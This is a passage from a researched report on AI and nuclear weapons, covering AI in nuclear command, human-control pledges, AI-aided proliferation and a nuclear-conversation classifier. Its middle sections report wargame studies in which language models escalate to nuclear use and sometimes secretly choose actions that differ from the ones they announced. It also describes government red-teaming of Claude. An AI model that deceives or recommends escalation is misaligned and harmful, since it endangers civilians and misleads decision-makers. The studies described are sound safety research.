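South Korea could reduce that risk by hedging. In November 2025 the United States said it would support a process leading to uranium enrichment and spent fuel reprocessing in South Korea for peaceful purposes. Enrichment and reprocessing plants could supply fuel for the country's power stations, but they would also let it build a weapon sooner if it stopped believing the American promise.

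## AI in nuclear command

Even without control over launches, artificial intelligence (AI) could shape what a president believes when ordering the use of nuclear weapons, because military staffs have begun using it to analyse intelligence and draft plans. Locks, codes and the two-person rule don't address this influence because they only limit who can fire a weapon. Most nuclear states have promised in some form that people will decide on nuclear use, but it is less clear how much control those people keep when software has prepared most of what they see.

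### Tasks short of a launch

American doctrine divides nuclear command into five functions: force management, planning, situation monitoring, decision-making and force direction (Shanahan 2025, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*). Only force direction, which means carrying out the president's decision, includes launching weapons. Jack Shanahan, a lieutenant general, was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center.

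The risk of using AI varies greatly between these functions. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) describes opportunities in planning and in predictive maintenance, where software estimates when a part is likely to fail. A mistake in maintenance might take a missile out of service needlessly, but people would usually have time to notice it. Situation monitoring leaves much less time to catch mistakes. According to Agahi's *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (2026), the American early-warning network already uses partly automated systems to detect and track possible missile launches, and AI could change how the network processes, checks and presents the data. AI can also help protect communications, for instance by looking for intruders in the networks that carry orders.

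American officials have said they intend to use AI in nuclear command, though not to launch weapons. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told a Senate subcommittee in March 2025 that the command would use AI and machine learning to "enable and accelerate decision-making". He added that AI would remain subordinate to human authority.

Outside experts disagree about how far this has gone. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state, including the United States, intended to put AI directly into its nuclear communications systems or formal decision procedures. In June 2026, Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, said that nuclear uses were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, apart from some work such as cybersecurity for NC3. The department was concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations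 and office work, and had used AI for analysis and planning in the war with Iran. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published that September, describes AI as already entering parts of the nuclear enterprise. (This is NTI, which campaigned for the recent American failsafe review.)

Some of the disagreement is about where nuclear command begins. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems, and many ordinary sensors and intelligence networks feed into them. An analyst who uses AI to track Iranian missile launchers is not working in nuclear command, but if a president later considers a nuclear option, that analyst's report may inform the decision. There is much better public evidence for this indirect influence than for AI inside the formal nuclear system.

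The best-documented case of automation in nuclear command is Perimeter, or Dead Hand, a system the Soviet Union built during the Cold War. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes how it worked. Once someone had switched it on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked whether a communications link to the leadership still worked. If the link was dead, which was taken as a sign that the leaders were dead too, the system passed the authority to launch to a lower-ranking official in a protected bunker, who made the final choice.

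Much less is public about what Russia and China are doing with modern AI. Kimball (2026) writes in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that both are racing with the United States to bring AI tools into conventional forces and nuclear command. Kimball directs the Arms Control Association, which campaigns for limits on nuclear weapons. The Russian and Chinese governments have published promises about human control but few details of the systems they would cover.

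### What governments have promised

Under a definition the US Defense Department adopted in 2012, a person is "in the loop" if a weapon can engage only targets that an operator has selected and authorised. A person "on the loop" can stop an automated action but does not have to approve it. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects the promises governments have made about nuclear weapons.

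| Date | Source | What people must control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| August 2022 | United States, Britain and France | "All actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use |
| October 2022 | US Nuclear Posture Review | The same actions, with a human "in the loop" |
| November 2024 | Presidents Biden and Xi | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| December 2024 | US defence act for 2025 | The execution of the president's decisions |
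| November 2025 | Chinese white paper | "Ultimate responsibility" and all relevant weapons systems |
| February 2026 | India | Decisions regarding nuclear weapons |
| May 2026 | US report to the NPT conference | "In all cases", informing and executing the president's decisions |
| 2026 | Russian report to the NPT conference | Human judgement must play "a decisive role" |

Pakistan has also said it supports the principle, so Israel and North Korea are the only nuclear states without a statement on the list.

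The wordings differ in which stages of a nuclear decision they cover. The American, British and French promise of 2022 covers both the information that reaches a leader and the order that follows. The statement by Joe Biden and Xi Jinping covers only the decision, so their governments could keep it while letting software write the whole assessment on which a president acted. The American law covers how the president's decisions are carried out. It states as policy, with no penalty attached, that AI should not compromise the principle of "requiring positive human actions" at that stage.

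Even the broader promises are hard to apply. Shanahan points out that the 2022 paper by the three Western powers did not mention AI. The State Department put the same language into a draft declaration on military AI, but the published version does not mention nuclear weapons. Governments have not agreed on what a person in the loop must know or be able to do, and Kimball writes that nuclear states have not held sustained talks on how each would apply the principle.

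American policy became less clear in June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) tells security agencies to adopt AI faster and to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. It requires AI systems to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and gives the Pentagon 90 days to update its directive on autonomous weapons. The memorandum does not mention nuclear weapons, but it rescinds Biden's memorandum on the same subject "and associated guidance". That guidance had forbidden agencies to use AI to remove people from nuclear decisions.

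The rescission removed an instruction to the agencies that buy and run AI systems, but it did not cancel the policy. Congress's statement is still law, and the administration had repeated the promise to keep a human in the loop only a month earlier. The White House also ordered a classified annex, which may contain a replacement instruction.

Russia accepts human control but resists attempts to define it. In its response to UN General Assembly resolution 79/239, on AI in the military domain, it called human control over weapons with AI an important constraint and said that the human decision-maker is responsible for the use of force. It opposed putting phrases such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, because international law does not define them. Pakistan used that phrase in its own response to the resolution, which urged every nuclear state to commit to such control.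 Russia is right that the term is vague, but rejecting it also leaves Russia free to decide what counts as control.

### Approving a machine's summary

In a hypothetical example of what Shanahan calls a cascading effect, a program that sorts satellite images misidentifies a fuel truck as a missile launcher. A language model, the type of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, writes a summary saying that launchers are leaving their base. Based on that summary, a planning tool raises its estimate of the risk of attack. An official then receives an image, a written report and a risk estimate that all agree, and has no easy way to tell that all three rest on the same mistake. The checks at Minot failed in the same way, when four groups relied on the same false belief.

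People tend to trust computers too much, especially when under stress and short of time. Researchers call this automation bias. A president who has less than ten minutes to respond to a warning cannot repeat the analysis behind it. Even specialists may be unable to reconstruct why a model reached its conclusion. The president could reject the warning but would need a reason, and the evidence that might provide one has already been processed by the same software.

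Shanahan adds that leaders may not know AI was involved. An intelligence analyst might use a language model to prepare a routine report, which somebody else then quotes in a nuclear briefing without mentioning the model. An enemy could also exploit these systems by feeding them false data or faking a recording of a general. Kimball worries about AI's role in warning, and also that commanders in a hurry may choose from a list of options that an algorithm generated and never consider a diplomatic move that it left out.

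Older computer programs have already reinforced governments' mistaken beliefs. The Soviet Union built a program called VRYAN to estimate the risk of an American first strike. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, officials fed it selected data that mostly confirmed what they already believed about American aggression. Its results contributed to a scare in 1983, when Soviet nuclear forces went to higher readiness during a NATO exercise called Able Archer.

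In September 1983, a Soviet warning system gave a false alarm of an American missile attack. Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a computer error and did not pass the alarm up the chain of command. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, writes that people imagine someone like Petrov when they speak of a human in the loop. Keating doubts that the next officer can be relied on to do the same, and cites a September 2026 CNN report about an American military incident involving AI and false intelligence during the war with Iran.

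Petrov's decision is a good argument for keeping people in nuclear command, but it depended on his knowing that the warning system could be wrong. An officer whose warning system had been right for years would have less reason to doubt it.

### The case for fewer false alarms

Petrov's story can also support the case for better machines, since a more accurate warning system would not have raised the alarm. In a few minutes, AI can compare far more radar, satellite and intelligence data than a human team can. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* suggests AI could give leaders more time to decide. A more accurate system would also be less likely to miss a real attack, so a government could feel safer waiting for confirmation before acting.

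The main technical objection is that nobody has good data for training such a system. There are many recordings of missile tests and satellite launches, but none of a nuclear attack. Engineers would have to rely on simulations, and an enemy planning a first strike would try to make it look unlike anything they had simulated.

The rarity of real attacks also limits how much AI can improve the reliability of alarms. Suppose a warning system examines 1,000 ambiguous events a year and wrongly labels 1% of them as attacks, producing ten false alarms. Suppose also that the chance of a real attack in any year is one in 1,000, and that the system would certainly detect it. Then about one alarm in 10,000 is real. If AI reduces the error rate tenfold, false alarms fall to one a year, a large gain, but still only about one alarm in 1,000 is real.

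These numbers are invented, but whenever real attacks are extremely rare, almost every alarm will be false, however good the system is. Somebody must therefore always be ready to disbelieve an alarm, and this becomes harder as the system improves. Guards at Y-12 ignored alarms because so many had been false, whereas officers with a system that rarely made mistakes would risk believing a false alarm.

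Whether AI gives leaders more time also depends on how governments use its speed. If analysis takes one minute instead of four, a president can use the other three to ask questions. But military planners may use the saved time to launch sooner, particularly if they believe the other side is also getting faster. The case for AI in early warning is therefore stronger when it provides a second assessment alongside existing sensors and procedures than when it shortens the time people have to object.

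### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have tested what language models recommend when they play national leaders or advise them. In an early study from 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, run eight imaginary countries for 14 simulated days. The models chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack. All five models escalated, often suddenly, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. GPT-4-Base, the only one that had not been trained on human ratings of its answers, was the most aggressive. These models are now several generations old, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

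*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports a more elaborate test. Kenneth Payne of King's College London had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear superpowers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intended action and then secretly chose one, which could differ from what they had announced. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The program occasionally replaced a choice with a more aggressive one to imitate accidents and unauthorised acts.

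| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened or began strategic nuclear attack | Reached all-out nuclear war |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Each model played 14 sides, counting both sides of the games against itself, so the last column represents one case for Gemini and two for GPT-5.2. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other, and the accident rule turned both into all-out war. The last column is therefore less alarming than it looks, but the first is still striking because no government has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945.

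None of the three models used any of the eight actions ranging from a minimal concession to surrender. The most accommodating move any model made was to return to its starting position, which accounted for 6.9% of all choices. Threats provoked the other side more often than they made it back down.

Time pressure seemed to strongly affect how GPT-5.2 played. In games with no deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time and lost every match against the other models. With a deadline, it used them every time and won 75% of its matches. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadline may not explain the whole change. If the deadline explains even part of the change, a model that gave cautious advice in a long exercise might advise differently in a fast-moving crisis.

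*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used a much larger sample instead of a long game. The team, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, had experts write 151 scenarios, 76 about escalation and 25 each about arms control, preventing proliferation and whether to build a bomb. The team varied which real country was being advised, and some versions included extra sentences that raised the stakes, for a total of 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times, giving 380,560 responses. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, ERNIE 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GLM-4.7, GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B.

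In the escalation scenarios, the models threatened or used nuclear weapons in 8% (ERNIE) to 23% (GLM) of their answers. Most of these were threats. Gemini chose to use nuclear weapons more often than any other model, in 1.9% of answers, but it was also the most likely to choose no escalation. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. The benchmark has no correct answers, so it cannot show whether this pattern reflects sensible analysis of a weak state with few alternatives or a stereotype from the training data.

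The low consistency is more troubling for anyone who wants advice, because a staff officer who asks once will not see how much the answers vary. Jensen and colleagues gave the models each escalation prompt five times, changing only the order of the options, and all five answers agreed only 43% of the time. They used a temperature setting that allows a good deal of randomness, and a lower one would probably have produced more agreement.

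Changing the language of a question can also change a model's recommendation. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models to advise a country in the last round of a board game. The country had nuclear weapons, its opponent had none, and launching guaranteed victory without retaliation. The prompt did not mention civilians or morality. The models were DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.2, Qwen3-Max, Mistral Large 3, Gemini Pro 3.1, Gemini Flash 3, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, with 30 runs for each combination of language and situation.

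When the country was already winning and had no need to launch, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40% of the English runs and none of the Japanese runs. When the two sides were level, it recommended a launch in 93% of the English runs and 17% of the Japanese runs. When launching was the only way to win, the language made little difference to Sonnet's recommendations. Gemini Pro 3.1 was also more restrained in Japanese when the country was winning, but five other models recommended launching in most runs regardless of language.

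A second experiment suggested that the language a model reasons in matters more than the language of the question. Given an English prompt, Sonnet launched in 37% of runs when told to reason in Japanese and 93% when told to reason in English. Touchent thinks that Japanese text contains memories of the atomic bombings, which lead the model to consider human suffering. That is plausible, but French also reduced Sonnet's launch rate to zero when it was winning, and France has no such history. Another reason for doubt is that telling Sonnet to reason in English, which it was already doing, raised its launch rate from 40% to 93%, a larger effect than the change of language that the experiment was meant to explain.

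Users can also try to make models more cautious. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated part of Rivera's wargame with one small model, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3. Reducing the temperature almost to zero cut the average escalation score by 48%, from 6.37 to 3.33. Asking the model to think about ways to de-escalate before acting cut the score by 57%, and the model then took no nuclear actions. Elbaum and Panter concluded that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature.

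That conclusion goes further than their evidence. They ran each version of the game ten times, from one peaceful starting point, and escalation still rose as the game went on. They did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims, so they could not tell prudent restraint from giving in. If one instruction can make a model cautious, another could make it reckless. Their result does support the more modest claim that a ministry using such tools should control the settings and standard instructions instead of leaving them to each user.

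OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released newer models since these tests, so the exact percentages may not apply to them. A game also leaves out most of what happens in a real command system. Mistakes have no real consequences, and no generals, lawyers or allies argue with the model. Some prompts told the model to win, and most offered a fixed list of actions. The models usually played the leader or gave final advice, whereas a government is more likely to use them to summarise reports.

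AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* similarly objects that studies like Payne's assume AI has been given power that no government is likely to give it. The games are therefore weak evidence of how likely a machine is to start a nuclear war. They are better evidence that a model's advice can depend on the deadline, the language used or chance, which matters even if the model only writes the first draft of an assessment.

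### Making threats more believable

Schwartz and Horowitz argue that the danger of automating a nuclear launch is itself a possible reason for governments to do it. A threat to use nuclear weapons against another nuclear power is hard to believe, since carrying it out would be suicidal. In the game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver can make the threat not to swerve believable by throwing the steering wheel out of the window where the other driver can see it. A machine that will launch whenever an enemy crosses a set line could make a nuclear threat believable in the same way, by removing the government's ability to back down.

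They tested this with survey experiments on British members of parliament and two samples of the British public. Everyone read about a future Russian invasion of Estonia. Some read a vague Russian warning to NATO against helping Estonia, others read an explicit nuclear threat, and others read an explicit threat that an automated system would carry out. Explicit threats were more believable than vague ones and made people more willing to give way. There was also some evidence in all three samples that automation made a threat more believable or more effective, but the results were "somewhat inconsistent". *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz 2026), their later article for a general audience, states the finding more firmly.

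A survey respondent has to accept a one-paragraph description as true, but a real government would ask whether the machine existed, whether it worked as described and whether the Russian president could switch it off. Moscow could prove some of this only by revealing how its command system worked, which would help an enemy attack it. If the president could still cancel the launch, the threat would be no more credible than an ordinary one.

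There are other good reasons to refuse. A false alarm could start a war before anyone had time to intervene, and an attacker who got into the system might be able to start one or prevent retaliation. Automated threats could also backfire. Compared with vague threats, they increased the British public's support for military spending and reduced its support for nuclear disarmament. The public, but not members of parliament, thought automation made accidental use more likely.

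A leader who delegates launch decisions to a machine also gives up power. Brinkmanship works partly because both sides can stop. In the autumn of 2022, Putin was able to play down the nuclear option after weeks of threats. With an automated launch system, he would have had to trust that nothing in the fighting around Kherson met its conditions for launch. Automation may still appeal to rulers who fear that disloyal generals will join a coup, but the people who maintain the software could join one too.

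The case for automation is stronger when the aim is retaliation. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have argued that the United States needs its own Dead Hand because new missiles could kill its leaders before they can respond. A government that is certain its forces will retaliate also has less reason to launch on an uncertain warning. But submarines already provide much of that certainty without the risk of a machine firing by mistake. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* calls automated retaliatory launch "highly risky" and recommends that governments avoid it.

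### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

AI could put pressure on launch decisions even if it played no part in making them. Nuclear states hide some of their weapons on submarines and mobile launchers so that they can retaliate after a surprise attack. Shanahan warns that if AI let one country find these forces reliably, its rivals could lose confidence in their ability to strike back. They might then build more weapons, plan to fire at the first warning, give commanders authority to launch earlier, or strike first in a crisis.

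The reasoning is sound and matches how states have behaved. Pakistan plans to disperse its weapons because it fears losing them in storage. It is still uncertain whether AI can expose enough of a rival's forces to make a first strike look possible. AI can search large numbers of images or sonar recordings quickly, but it cannot find a submarine that no sensor has detected. An attacker would also have to locate nearly every weapon at the same moment and destroy them all before any could move or fire.

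Suppose a country has 20 hidden launchers and its enemy has a 90% chance of locating each one. If the chances are independent, the probability of finding all 20 is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. On average two would escape, and two launchers could destroy several cities. Even with a 99% chance of locating each launcher, the enemy would have an 18% chance of missing at least one. The chances may not be independent, because a single breakthrough could reveal a whole class of launcher. A state with only a few launchers is also much easier to disarm. The defender can respond with decoys, better concealment or AI of its own.

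A first strike against Russia or the United States looks unrealistic for the foreseeable future, while countries with smaller arsenals, such as North Korea and Pakistan, have more reason to worry. But governments may react even when a rival has no proven ability to carry out such a strike. A government cannot test whether its submarines are still hidden from an enemy's secret system, so it may prepare for the worst. An American or Chinese lead in AI could make other governments nervous even if it had not revealed any of their submarines. The Federation of American Scientists expects an arms race if states come to doubt that their forces would survive.

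Autonomous conventional weapons could add to the pressure. Kimball fears that AI-planned strikes might hit nuclear facilities and provoke nuclear retaliation, and writes that India carried out such an attack on Pakistan in 2025. Clary found little evidence that India had struck a nuclear storage site, but an officer watching Indian missiles hit air bases could not have been sure of the next one's target.

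### Firebreaks, disclosure and failsafe reviews

An international ban on automated launch would be the simplest safeguard to state. Kimball wants the main nuclear powers to make a formal, ideally binding, commitment to human control and to discuss "firebreaks" in their command systems that would block AI-enabled steps towards nuclear escalation. In July 2026, Nobel laureates, technologists and nuclear experts meeting in Rome urged governments to avoid the reckless use of AI in nuclear operations.

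A binding agreement would be hard to verify. Inspectors could count missiles under New START because missiles are large and stay the same between visits. Software isn't visible from outside and can be changed in minutes, and no government will show a rival the code that controls its nuclear forces. Kimball also proposes that military officials report regularly on their use of AI, with independent audits. A country's own experts could carry out the audits, but other governments would have to trust the results.

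Some steps reduce the danger without software inspections. A government that gives up plans for prompt retaliation has more time to discover that an alarm is false, whether a person or a program made the mistake. Military planners would find this the hardest change to accept, because they fear losing weapons and communications in a first strike. This is the always/never problem: measures that prevent unwanted launches, including those caused by AI, can also make it harder to launch when ordered.

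Shanahan proposes measures that a defence ministry could start immediately. Analysts should have to disclose any use of generative AI in work that supports nuclear options. Officials should map where AI in conventional systems could influence a nuclear decision, and test those links with red teams, groups that deliberately try to make a system fail. People should also set limits on AI agents, which can act on their own initiative. He notes that enforcing a list of prohibited actions is much harder than giving an agent a specific task.

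Disclosing the use of AI in a briefing takes little effort and deals directly with its hidden influence. But disclosure depends on staff admitting to a shortcut, and the history of Minot suggests that people under pressure will skip paperwork they think unnecessary. Automatic records of which software produced each part of a report would be more dependable.

In the most comprehensive proposal, the Nuclear Threat Initiative calls on every nuclear state to carry out independent failsafe reviews that also cover AI. Past reviews could assume that systems mostly behaved as designed and that engineers could test them adequately. Neither assumption is safe for a language model that gives different answers to the same question. Few AI developers or nuclear officers understand both advanced AI and nuclear operations.

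A country can carry out such a review without a treaty or its rivals' trust, which makes it the most practical of these proposals while arms control talks are stalled. But the findings will probably stay secret, as most of the American ones have. Reviews would also have to be more frequent than in the United States, where three decades passed between the Kirkpatrick committee's report and the next full review. AI companies replace their models within months, and a review of one version may be little help in judging the next.

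## AI and the acquisition of nuclear weapons

Artificial intelligence could also make it easier to acquire a nuclear weapon. Researchers use the word "uplift" for the help a person gets from an AI system beyond what books, the internet and other people already offer. How much uplift matters depends on what the user lacks. A terrorist group lacks fissile material, while a government with a secret programme needs factories, skilled staff and a way to avoid detection.

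The basic principles of nuclear weapons have been public for decades. Princeton CITP's *AI "Born Secret"?* recounts that in 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton student, designed a nuclear weapon on paper using public sources. The American government classified his work and made it illegal to distribute. Nobody built the weapon, so the episode does not prove that the design would have worked, but it suggests that even then other requirements for a weapon were harder to obtain than written explanations.

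### Scarce experts and scarce material

Allison and Herzog argue that AI could do the work of specialists whom a weapons programme struggles to recruit. Companies train language models to be good at science and mathematics in general because customers will pay for it, and this training also gives the models some skills relevant to weapons. In the worst case Allison and Herzog consider, leading systems might rival whole weapon design teams within a few years, partly by supplying tacit knowledge.

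AI technical advice would help some governments more than others. Libya had drawings and manuals but too few people who could use them, so an AI system that answered technicians' questions at any hour might have saved it time. It would not have fixed absenteeism among scientists or the unreliable electricity supply. Iran already has experienced engineers and would gain less. The country most likely to benefit is one with good factories and a competent administration but few nuclear specialists.

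Bajema and Zarka (2025), in *Revolution or Evolution*, took a more cautious view after a year-long study sponsored by the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency. They surveyed specialists in nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and held a workshop on the next five to ten years. They concluded that AI was changing the spread of these weapons gradually and had not yet revolutionised it. Their heading for nuclear weapons, "Efficiency, Not Accessibility", suggests that AI would help existing programmes more than newcomers. One reason is that AI needs data to learn from and can directly help only with work that has been digitised. The findings rest on the informed opinions of people who advise governments, because there were few real cases to study.

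For *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*, Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025) interviewed 32 experts for NTI. Several were seriously worried that AI and advanced manufacturing together could make secret uranium enrichment easier, though the interviewees also stressed how hard it is to create and maintain a weapons programme. Easier enrichment would weaken the usual reassurance that the difficulty of producing fissile material is the main barrier to a weapon. However, the experts were describing what might happen, and the interviews did not aim at a consensus.

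A terrorist group would be more likely to steal nuclear material than to make it. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance* (Case Lackner and Kara, 2025), a study for the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, covered theft and sabotage but not weapon design. It drew on meetings between AI developers and nuclear security experts in the second half of 2025. Participants expected AI to help attackers mainly with gathering information and planning, and to make familiar kinds of attack easier rather than create new ones. They disagreed about how much of this was new, since older software could also sift large amounts of data. AI has since become better at breaking into computers, and Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 had the strongest overall hacking skills of any models it had released. However, Case Lackner and Kara thought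 an attacker would probably still need to physically enter the highest-risk nuclear sites.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) also says that AI could speed up existing threats. It suggests that strengthening security at nuclear sites may be more useful than focusing on AI models' capabilities, because the main obstacle is access to material rather than knowledge. The forum, which paid for the Vienna workshops, represents AI companies and so has an interest in a conclusion that leaves most of the work to others. The National Academies committee had no such interest but also identified material as the main barrier.

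### A race between hiding and finding

A government that makes its own material has to keep the work hidden, so AI's effect on secrecy may matter as much as its effect on expertise. Allison and Herzog built a mathematical model of this contest. Their index of advantage is

advantage = ability to conceal − ability to detect.

The index is a concealment score minus a detection score. For 2025 the assigned scores are 20 and 50, so the index starts at −30. Inspectors and intelligence agencies are likely to find a secret programme while the index is negative, and the programme is more likely to escape them when it is positive.

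The two scores grow in different ways. Concealment rises smoothly, because companies keep improving AI and manufacturing tools for commercial reasons. Detection rises in steps, because governments tend to improve monitoring after a crisis. In the slowest of the three scenarios, which assumes that AI soon levels off, the concealment score after *t* years is

120 / (1 + 5e^(−0.23*t*)).

This is an S-shaped curve that starts at 20 and flattens as it approaches 120. Detection gains five points in year three and four more in year seven.

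| Year | Concealment | Detection | Advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 20 | 50 | −30 |
| 3 | 34 | 55 | −21 |
| 6 | 53 | 55 | −2 |
| 7 | 60 | 59 | +1 |
| 10 | 80 | 59 | +21 |

Concealment overtakes detection after about 6.3 years. Governments make the second upgrade about nine months later, but it is slightly too small to restore detection's lead. If they made it in year six instead, concealment would overtake detection about seven months later than it does.

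The model converts the index into a risk using an assumed average rate of one new secret government weapons programme every 20 years. Once concealment is well ahead of detection, each attempt has a 10% chance of discovery, so every year of that lead adds about 0.045 (0.05 × 0.9) to the expected number of undetected attempts. In the slowest scenario, the expected number after ten years is 0.17, which gives about a 16% chance (1 − e^(−0.17)) that at least one attempt goes undetected.

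The other two scenarios use faster growth. Allison and Herzog also tested a "moonshot" of three much larger detection upgrades, in years one, three and six. In a further version, more governments try to acquire nuclear weapons when concealment is far ahead of detection, raising the rate of attempts to as much as four times its normal level.

| | Limited AI | Disruptive AI | Transformative AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
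| Assumed doubling time | 3 years | 25 months | 7 months |
| Year in which concealment takes the lead | 6.3 | 4.4 | 1.1 |
| Chance of an undetected attempt within ten years | 16% | 23% | 33% |
| With the moonshot | Under 1% | 12% | 32% |
| With extra temptation and no moonshot | 16% | 30% | 76% |
| With both | Under 1% | 12% | 59% |

The crossing dates for the two faster scenarios follow from the published formula. Better detection almost removes the risk if AI progresses slowly but barely affects it if AI progresses very fast. Allison and Herzog conclude that in that case governments would have to restrict the technology itself or reduce countries' reasons for wanting a bomb.

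### Testing the assumptions

The numbers are illustrative, and Allison and Herzog say the model is not meant to predict anything. They chose the starting scores to express a general view that detection is ahead today. If detection started at 40 instead of 50, concealment would overtake it in the slowest scenario after 4.8 years rather than 6.3.

In the model, concealment must eventually overtake detection, because concealment can approach 120 while detection never rises above 59 with ordinary upgrades or 82 with the moonshot. The near-zero risk for Limited AI with the moonshot therefore depends on ending the analysis after ten years. On the same curve, concealment would overtake detection about four months later unless governments upgraded detection again, as they probably would.

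In the model, a secret programme's chance of discovery falls sharply, from about 98% when detection leads concealment by ten points to about 12% when concealment leads by ten. The model starts with detection 30 points ahead (a gap of −30), which makes discovery practically certain. That is hard to reconcile with experience, since inspectors missed almost all of Iraq's programme before 1991.

The growth rates are the weakest part of Allison and Herzog's argument. They took the three-year doubling time from technologies such as 3D printing and the seven-month one from the pace of leading AI systems. Neither rate measures how quickly it becomes easier to hide a nuclear programme. An enrichment plant's size and heat can give it away, and an AI model that can do twice as much scientific work does not halve either.

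The assumed rate of attempts also has little support. Allison and Herzog assume that about ten technically advanced countries each have a 0.5% chance per year of starting a secret programme. They compare this with the two secret programmes that, by their count, began after 1991 and came to light by 2024. That is a very small sample, and it excludes any programme that stayed hidden.

Allison and Herzog's tests show that the temptation effect is among the most influential assumptions. Increasing it from its lowest to its highest tested value more than doubles the ten-year risk, which supports their advice to offer worried governments security assurances as well as buying better sensors. They also write that raising the minimum chance of discovery from 10% to 15% would halve the risk in the fastest scenarios, but by their formula the risk would fall by only about 6%.

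The model is therefore more useful for thinking about policy than for estimating risk. Its best-supported lesson is that even a large improvement in detection may come too late if tools for concealment improve steadily and governments wait for a scandal before they respond.

### Can states absorb the technology?

In *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, Alexander Montgomery, a political scientist at Reed College in Oregon, argues that new technologies will have little net effect on the spread of nuclear weapons. He reasons that an organisation that acquires a technology must still learn to use it and rebuild its existing work around it, while other governments respond with better monitoring, export controls or sabotage.

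Montgomery's main evidence is the Khan network, which supplied exactly the technology its customers wanted and so should have been an easy case for the opposite view. Khan's stolen centrifuge plans were incomplete and inaccurate, and Pakistan abandoned work on a simpler machine to use them. Montgomery cites Scott Kemp's estimate that the resulting design took six years to complete, while countries that developed simple centrifuges themselves took two years on average. Khan's customers received the same difficult design. Because they all used similar parts, intelligence agencies also learned what to look for.

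Montgomery is too generous in calling the net effect a success for non-proliferation. Pakistan got its bomb, and Iran's enrichment industry grew out of Khan's design. Montgomery himself accepts that centrifuges have contributed to the size of North Korea's stockpile, although the country's first test used plutonium.

Allison and Herzog cite his argument and reply that AI spreads differently from earlier nuclear technology. Businesses and the public already use AI, so most countries have people who know how to work with it. They compare this with Ukraine, where drone-racing hobbyists became the core of the military's drone operations.

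The comparison with drone racing shows that civilian skills can move quickly into military work. But a racing drone is cheap, and a pilot who crashes one can try again the same afternoon. A nuclear programme has to build large plants and keep them running, and its mistakes can take months to find. The argument that AI could help such a programme is stronger for learning than for organisation. An AI model can answer questions about a design, so a country might absorb one faster than Pakistan did using blueprints. It would still need managers who let staff report failures honestly, which Iraq's centrifuge team did not have in 1987.

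Montgomery has good reason to expect governments to respond to new methods of proliferation, since they tightened controls after discovering both Iraq's programme and Khan's network. Each time, however, they acted only after a country had spent years evading the old controls. Allison and Herzog base their model on the same history, and disagree with Montgomery mostly about whether AI will leave governments enough time to catch up.

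### A filter for nuclear conversations

AI companies can also try to stop their products from helping people acquire nuclear weapons. In April 2024 Anthropic began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) to assess whether its Claude models posed a nuclear proliferation risk. NNSA staff spent a year trying to get dangerous answers from Claude in a secure environment. The agency then gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that could be shared outside the government. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into harmless and worrying ones. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) covered the classifier's announcement in August 2025.

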